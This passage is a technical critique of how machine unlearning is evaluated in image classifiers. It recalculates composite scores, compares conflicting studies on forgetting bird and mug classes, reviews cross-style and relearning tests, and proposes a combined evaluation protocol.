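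However, better features alone would have to explain a very large gain. With random classes, EC scored 4 points above its retrained reference. The same advantage in the bird experiment would give about 27 percent, but EC scored 45.5. The remaining 19 points are about as large as the whole removal effect. The benefit is also not general. EC never beat the original model's Office-Home score in the ResNet-50 experiments, and on Swin-T, a variant of EC that used the classification loss only at the final layer lowered CUB accuracy from 74.4 to 61.5 percent.

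Retained bird structure is therefore the more likely explanation, but this arithmetic doesn't prove it. Extra training may help a network with weak bird features more than one whose features are already good, so the benefit may differ between the two experiments. Both explanations could also be partly true.

A direct control would apply EC to the retrained model, which never saw the bird-like classes:

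1. Train the EC modules on the retain set only, so that they contain no information from the removed images.
2. Choose 100 retained classes unlike birds as a substitute forget set, since the contrastive loss needs images to act on.
3. Run EC with the same settings and measure accuracy on CUB.

If the score rises from 22.8 to around 45 percent, EC's training is enough to explain the result without any bird photographs from ImageNet. If it stays below about 27 percent, EC's high score in the original experiment depended on what the network had learned from those photographs. An intermediate score would indicate roughly how much each explanation contributes. Lee and colleagues don't report this control, which would need only one more run of EC and its module training because the retrained model already exists.

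### How the composite score hides the failure

Lee and colleagues rank EC first in the bird experiment, using a harmonic mean of nine scores:

H-Mean = 9 / Σ_i (1/s_i).

Each s_i has a maximum of 100. Two are 100 minus the accuracy on forgotten classes, one for training images and one for held-out images. Two more are the accuracies on retained classes. Three are 100 minus the gap from the retrained model on a downstream dataset. The last two are 100 minus the CKA with the original model, in percent, and 100 × (1 − |IDI|), with a minimum of 10.

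EC's nine scores, calculated from the published results, are 100, 71.50, 100, 72.14, 99.08, 77.36, 99.68, 22.11 and 79.70. Their harmonic mean is 64.90, but the published value is 69.98. The table gives some of the published and recalculated scores, along with the score the retrained model would get.

| Model | Published H-Mean | Recalculated H-Mean |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 64.12 | 72.72 |
| Retrained | None | 67.34 |
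| EC | 69.98 | 64.90 |
| CU | 56.13 | 56.13 |
| DUCK | 54.35 | 54.35 |

On the recalculated scores, SCRUB ranks first and EC second among the unlearning methods. The published scores for the other eight methods match the formula to within a few hundredths of a point, as does EC's score of 85.75 for random classes. One wrong figure in each of the two rows could explain the discrepancy. For example, EC's score would be about 70 if its CKA were 71.6 percent instead of the published 77.9. The composite scores could equally be wrong.

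The composite would hide EC's failure on birds even without this discrepancy. EC still scores 77.36 out of 100 on CUB, the most relevant test, despite a gap of 22.64 points, which is larger than the entire removal effect. If EC matched the retrained model perfectly on CUB, its recalculated composite would rise only from 64.9 to 66.3.

The similarity score has a much larger influence on the composite, and it is flawed because it penalizes any similarity to the original model. The retrained model gets a similarity score of only 21.35, and 13.81 with random classes. The latter brings its composite down to 57.3, well below CU's 70.7 and EC's 85.8. The retrained model is the reference for successful forgetting, so it should not score so far below a method that approximates it.

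Replacing that item with similarity to the retrained model would fix the second problem but not the first. For a forget set of birds, an evaluator could require acceptable results on CUB and on the retained classes before averaging any scores. EC and CU would then fail on CUB, and SCRUB would fail on retained accuracy, regardless of their other scores.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kim and colleagues ran the same bird experiment and got very different results for CU and SCRUB. The table gives the accuracies from both studies, in percent.

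| Method | CUB: Kim and colleagues | CUB: Lee and colleagues | Held-out retained classes: Kim and colleagues | Held-out retained classes: Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 37.3 | 37.2 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| SCAR | 38.5 | 40.6 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| DUCK | 33.6 | 29.1 | 73.6 | 70.9 |
| CU | 13.7 | 46.7 | 46.2 | 73.5 |
| SCRUB | 5.3 | 23.5 | 4.2 | 63.8 |

Pseudo-labelling gives nearly identical results in both studies, and SCAR's are close, so the datasets and the k-NN test can't explain differences of 18 and 33 points. Accuracy on the retained classes explains them better. CU and SCRUB badly damaged the network in the earlier study, but in the later one CU left it working well and SCRUB moderately well.

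The training settings probably caused this. The settings that Kim and colleagues carried over from random classes allowed up to 80 epochs for CU and 90 for SCRUB. Lee and colleagues searched for settings again and trained CU for 20 epochs and SCRUB for 21. Kim and colleagues don't report the exact number of epochs or the learning rates for their runs, so the effect of longer training can't be separated from that of larger updates.

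CU fails in both studies, but in opposite directions. It scored 10 points below the retrained model on CUB in the earlier study and 24 points above it in the later one. Both results depend on the method's settings. Saving the network every few epochs and plotting its accuracy on CUB, Office-Home and the retained classes would be more informative. If only the CUB accuracy falls, the forgetting is specific to birds, but if all three fall together, the method is damaging the network.

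## Other image styles and further training

Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each report a single k-NN accuracy for Office-Home, averaged over its four image styles and measured on frozen features. Their results can't rule out that an unlearned model could match the retrained model on this score and still recognise mugs in clip art, or regain the ability to recognise mugs after further training.

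### Reporting each style separately

Unlearning ImageNet's mug classes mostly targets photographs of mugs, while Office-Home shows mugs in all four of its styles. An evaluator can therefore test whether the model also forgets mugs in pictures that look quite different from photographs.

An average over image styles can hide whether forgetting persists in each style. The accuracies in this table are invented, and the last column is the unlearned model's loss in accuracy divided by the removal effect.

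| Style | Original | Unlearned | Retrained | Share of removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real World | 86 | 72 | 70 | 88% |
| Clipart | 66 | 65 | 54 | 8% |
| Average | 76 | 68.5 | 62 | 54% |

The model forgot nearly everything it should have in photographs and almost nothing in clip art, so the average of about half is misleading. DUCK and fine-tuning both had shares of about 50 percent on Office-Home, and a breakdown by style would show whether either forgot unevenly.

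What k-NN tests also depends on the style of the labelled examples. If they are all clip art, it tests whether clip-art mugs lie close to one another, and if they are all photographs, whether a clip-art mug lies close to photographed mugs. Both versions are worth running because forgetting could weaken the link between styles while leaving the clip-art group intact.

Each style has about 3,900 images on average. Testing on one fifth of them gives a standard error of roughly 1.7 percentage points at 66 percent accuracy, and testing every image once over five splits reduces it to about 0.8.

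### Forgetting a class in sketches

Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) directly studied how forgetting spreads between image styles in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*. They used 26 DomainNet classes in four styles (real, sketch, clipart and painting) and made a model forget tigers, lions or scissors, one at a time, in sketches only. Photographs, paintings and clip art of the forgotten class stayed in the retain set.

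Their model gives each pair of an image x and a label y a number called an energy, and predicts the label with the lowest energy:

E(x, y) = w · (f(x) ⊙ e(y)) + b.

Here f(x) is the image's feature vector from a ResNet-18, e(y) is a learned vector for the label, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Unlearning raises the energy of sketched tigers paired with the label "tiger" and keeps other energies near their old values. Another term, added to spread the forgetting, raises the energy of retained images at their correct labels, most strongly for images that resemble the forgotten sketches according to DINOv2, a separate image encoder.

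The table gives percentages for tiger, lion and scissors, in that order. The original model's accuracy on the retain set was about 96 percent.

| Model | Error on sketches of the class | Error on the class in other styles | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 19.9 / 46.7 / 54.9 | 3.3 / 4.1 / 4.5 | 96.2 / 96.1 / 97.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.2 / 18.2 / 36.6 | 2.6 / 1.9 / 1.4 | 97.2 / 97.5 / 96.3 |
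| Gradient ascent | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 85.3 / 70.0 / 72.4 |
| Ahmed and colleagues' method | 96.1 / 99.4 / 100 | 83.7 / 98.5 / 99.2 | 76.7 / 80.9 / 77.2 |

Ahmed and colleagues count a high error in the other styles as success, and say that with retraining "the deletion never takes place" because the model relearns the class from its other pictures. This criterion makes sense for an owner who wants the whole concept gone. Under the privacy standard, though, a model meant to forget only sketched lions should not misclassify 98.5 percent of the other lions.

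The spreading term isn't the only cause, because gradient ascent has no such term and still made the model fail on every style. Switching off the term in the paper's own method lowered the error on sketched tigers from 96.1 to 73.6 percent. The paper gives no figure for tigers in other styles, so it is unclear how far the method's effect spreads across styles without the term.

The features may not have changed much either. For each label, the energy is a weighted sum of the image features, like a score from an ordinary classifier head. The model uses the same label vector for every tiger picture, whatever its style, so changing that vector can suppress tigers in all four styles. When Ahmed and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the heads, the error on sketched tigers still reached 60.6 percent. A new classifier trained on the frozen features might recognise all these tigers,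 but the experiments measure only the model's own predictions.

### Spread to similar classes

Forgetting one class also lowered accuracy on retained classes. Accuracy on lions fell by 75 percent after the model forgot sketched tigers, and accuracy on pliers fell by 46 percent after it forgot sketched scissors. But accuracy on tigers fell by only 9 percent after the model forgot sketched lions. The DINOv2 similarity between lions and tigers was about the same in both directions (0.55 and 0.56), so similarity alone predicts the size of the loss poorly.

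In the tiger experiment, accuracy fell by a median of 28 percent for retained classes above a similarity threshold and 11 percent for the rest. Across all 25 retained classes, the correlation between similarity to tigers and lost accuracy was 0.76, though Ahmed and colleagues note that most of this correlation comes from lions. The correlation was 0.52 when they trained only the heads and 0.63 when they trained the last stage of the backbone without the spreading term.

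They suggest that such spread could be useful in face recognition, where close look-alikes might help someone reconstruct a deleted identity. It complicates a transfer test, though, because a model that loses lions along with tigers will score lower on a downstream dataset of big cats, and the lower score could be mistaken for more thorough forgetting of tigers. The evaluator should compare the unlearned and retrained models separately on the nearest retained classes.

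### Other unlearning studies on the same datasets

*Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (Devalapally, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that learned a class in one style can still recognise it after adapting to another. For example, a model might learn all 65 Office-Home classes from art, then adapt to clip art using unlabelled pictures that omit three of the classes. The adapted models still recognised 58.1 percent of new-style pictures of the omitted classes on Office-Home and 38.7 percent on DomainNet-126. Fine-tuning on the retained classes reduced these figures only to 49.2 and 20.4 percent. A model can therefore recognise a class in a style in which it has never seen that class.

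Devalapally and colleagues' unlearning method generates artificial images that the model assigns to the forgotten classes, and trains the model to label them differently as it adapts. Accuracy on the forgotten classes falls to zero, the same as for a model retrained without them and adapted in the same way. On Office-Home, accuracy on the retained classes was 75.1 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for the retrained model. The researchers warn that suppressing outputs may not be true unlearning, so examining the frozen features would be a natural next test.

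Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, remove a style instead of a class. Their example is a self-driving car that should recognise real cars but ignore drawings of cars on advertisements. After they made CLIP forget clip art, its accuracy on Office-Home's clip art fell from 61.0 to 15.1 percent, while accuracy on each of the other styles fell by at most 1.3 points. Photographs were harder to forget, perhaps because CLIP trained mostly on photographs. Accuracy on Real World, Office-Home's photograph style, fell only from 81.3 to 55.5 percent. Their tables list every style separately, which is a good way to report class unlearning too.

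Kawamura and colleagues explain that styles are hard to remove from CLIP because its features for different styles overlap heavily, whereas its features for different classes are well separated. That overlap should make it easier to forget a class in every style at once, because an update that changes the features of photographed mugs would probably change those of drawn mugs too. An ImageNet ResNet-50 does much worse on clip art than on photographs, so its features for the two styles may overlap less, and it may forget a class less evenly across them.

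*Open Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (2026) criticises earlier work on style removal because it used the same classes for unlearning and testing, which can't show whether the forgetting extends to other classes. Class unlearning has the equivalent problem when the evaluator tests the forgotten class only in the image style used for unlearning.

### Fine-tuning on retained images

Many downstream users update the whole network instead of freezing it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training can bring back what a model has forgotten. Their forget sets contained individual images rather than whole classes. In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had to forget 500 of its 5,000 airplane images, chosen because they were atypical and therefore hard for a model to classify without training on them.

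Siddiqui and colleagues spent 100 epochs on unlearning and then fine-tuned the whole network for ten epochs at a low learning rate. With SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers (a method that pushes features away from their original values), accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50 percent to nearly 100, even when the fine-tuning used only retained images. A model retrained without the 500 forgotten images stayed slightly below 50 percent under the same fine-tuning, so the recovery must have come from something that remained in the unlearned models.

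The contrast depends on the choice of images. With typical or randomly chosen airplanes, the retrained model was already almost perfect, so there was little to recover. Recovery was also somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on test images that the model had never trained on instead of the retained images. Someone who fine-tunes on their own pictures may therefore recover less than someone who has the original training set.

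Recovery was strongest for methods that had barely changed the network's weights. Adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retain set gave much better resistance to recovery, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. A small distance between the original and unlearned weights is a warning sign that can be measured without a retrained model.

These results may not carry over to forgetting a whole class. In the airplane experiment, 4,500 airplanes stayed in the retain set, so fine-tuning kept teaching the model to use the label "airplane". When a whole class is missing, every retained image teaches the model to avoid the missing class's label. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an original CIFAR-10 model on seven classes, and its accuracy on the other three fell from 93.9 to 52.5 percent. Even if further training restored the features of a forgotten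 class, the model's own predictions would probably not reveal it, so the evaluator would have to freeze the network again after fine-tuning and fit a new classifier.

### How fast the retrained model learns the class

An evaluator can also time how quickly the model relearns the forgotten class from a few images, as Yong and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. A fast recovery proves little by itself, because the retrained model may learn the class quickly too, so it has to go through the same training. Let T(h) be the number of epochs that extractor h needs to reach a chosen accuracy on the class. The useful figure is the unlearned extractor's time divided by the retrained one's,

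T(h_u) / T(h_r).

A ratio well below 1 suggests that the unlearned model kept some of what it had learned about the class. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, POUR-D's ratio was about a third in the runs where the model recovered the class.

Both models should start with the same new head. An old head could distort the timing, because training would first have to undo whatever unlearning did to its weights. The images, their order and the learning rate should also be the same.

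Slow recovery can be a sign of damage rather than forgetting, since a badly damaged network learns everything slowly. Timing how long both models take to learn a class that neither has seen would help to tell the two apart. If the unlearned model is slow to learn that class too, its slowness on robins is not evidence of forgetting.

Relearning time is weaker evidence of forgetting when a method optimises for it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to slow relearning, partly by repeatedly blending the network's weights with random ones. Under the privacy standard, an unlearned model only has to relearn at the same speed as a model retrained without the forgotten data.

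### Recovering a class by changing the head

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, measure how far a small update to the head can restore a forgotten class. The extractor stays frozen, and the update uses artificial feature vectors instead of real images. Their Relearning Score combines the gain on the forgotten class with the loss on the retained ones:

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f).

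R_f is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes, with both changes as fractions. ΔRS is RS minus the score of a model retrained without the same class. A high RS with a ΔRS near zero means only that the class is easy to learn from the other classes' features.

The table shows the average percent accuracy on the forgotten class after the update, for ResNet-18 models that each forgot one class. Before the update, all these averages were below 13 percent.

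| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Random labelling | 71.6 | 81.9 | 49.6 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |

On CIFAR-100, SalUn recovered 35.7 percent, less than the retrained model, so this result does not by itself show that SalUn failed to forget. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB came close to the retrained model, as it did in the probe experiments.

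The control was less informative when CIFAR-100 models forgot five or ten classes together. The update recovered nothing from the retrained model, but a comparison method using a few real images of each class recovered 8 to 11 percent. The zero recovery therefore reflects a weak update, and a positive ΔRS means less in that setting. Dehghani and colleagues call the multi-class version more fragile and say a failure to relearn doesn't prove complete erasure. Because the extractor never changes, their score also can't predict what happens when a user trains the whole network.

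### A combined protocol

All of the experiments in the next table include a retrained model, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Study | What the model forgot | Training after unlearning | What the retrained control shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | One class in sketches | None | Output error in each group of styles |
| Devalapally and colleagues | Three classes | Adaptation to a new style, during unlearning | Output accuracy in the new style |
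| Siddiqui and colleagues | Individual images | Whole network, mostly on retained images | Recovery under the same training |
| Yong and colleagues | One class | Fine-tuning on five forgotten images | Relearning speed |
| Dehghani and colleagues | One or more classes | Head only | Recovery under the same update |

A fuller test of an ImageNet model could combine these parts with the frozen readout on Office-Home:

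1. Remove the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to Office-Home's, and train at least three reference models without them.
2. Freeze the original, unlearned and retrained extractors. Measure k-NN and linear-probe accuracy in each style, then repeat with photographs as the labelled examples and the other styles as test images.
3. Fine-tune a copy of each model for ten epochs on retained ImageNet images. Save the network after every epoch and repeat the second step on each saved version.
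4. Give new copies of the models identical new heads, and train each whole network on five images per forgotten class together with retained images. Record how quickly accuracy rises on held-out images of the forgotten classes.
5. Repeat the fourth step with classes that no model has seen, such as Office-Home's scissors and paper clips, to check for general damage.

At each step, the unlearned model should perform within the range of the reference models. If it first outperforms them in the third step, further training has restored something that the frozen readout did not detect. If it outperforms them only in the fourth, its features still help it learn the forgotten classes, even though neither classifier could detect this advantage.

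The fine-tuning adds little to the time needed to produce the reference models. Ten epochs would take a little over four hours per model on the graphics card that Kim and colleagues used.

None of these studies reports frozen-feature accuracy by style after a model has forgotten whole ImageNet classes, and none fine-tunes such a model and then tests its features again on a downstream dataset. The breakdown by style would be easier to add, because anyone who still has Kim and colleagues' models could group the existing Office-Home predictions by style without training anything.
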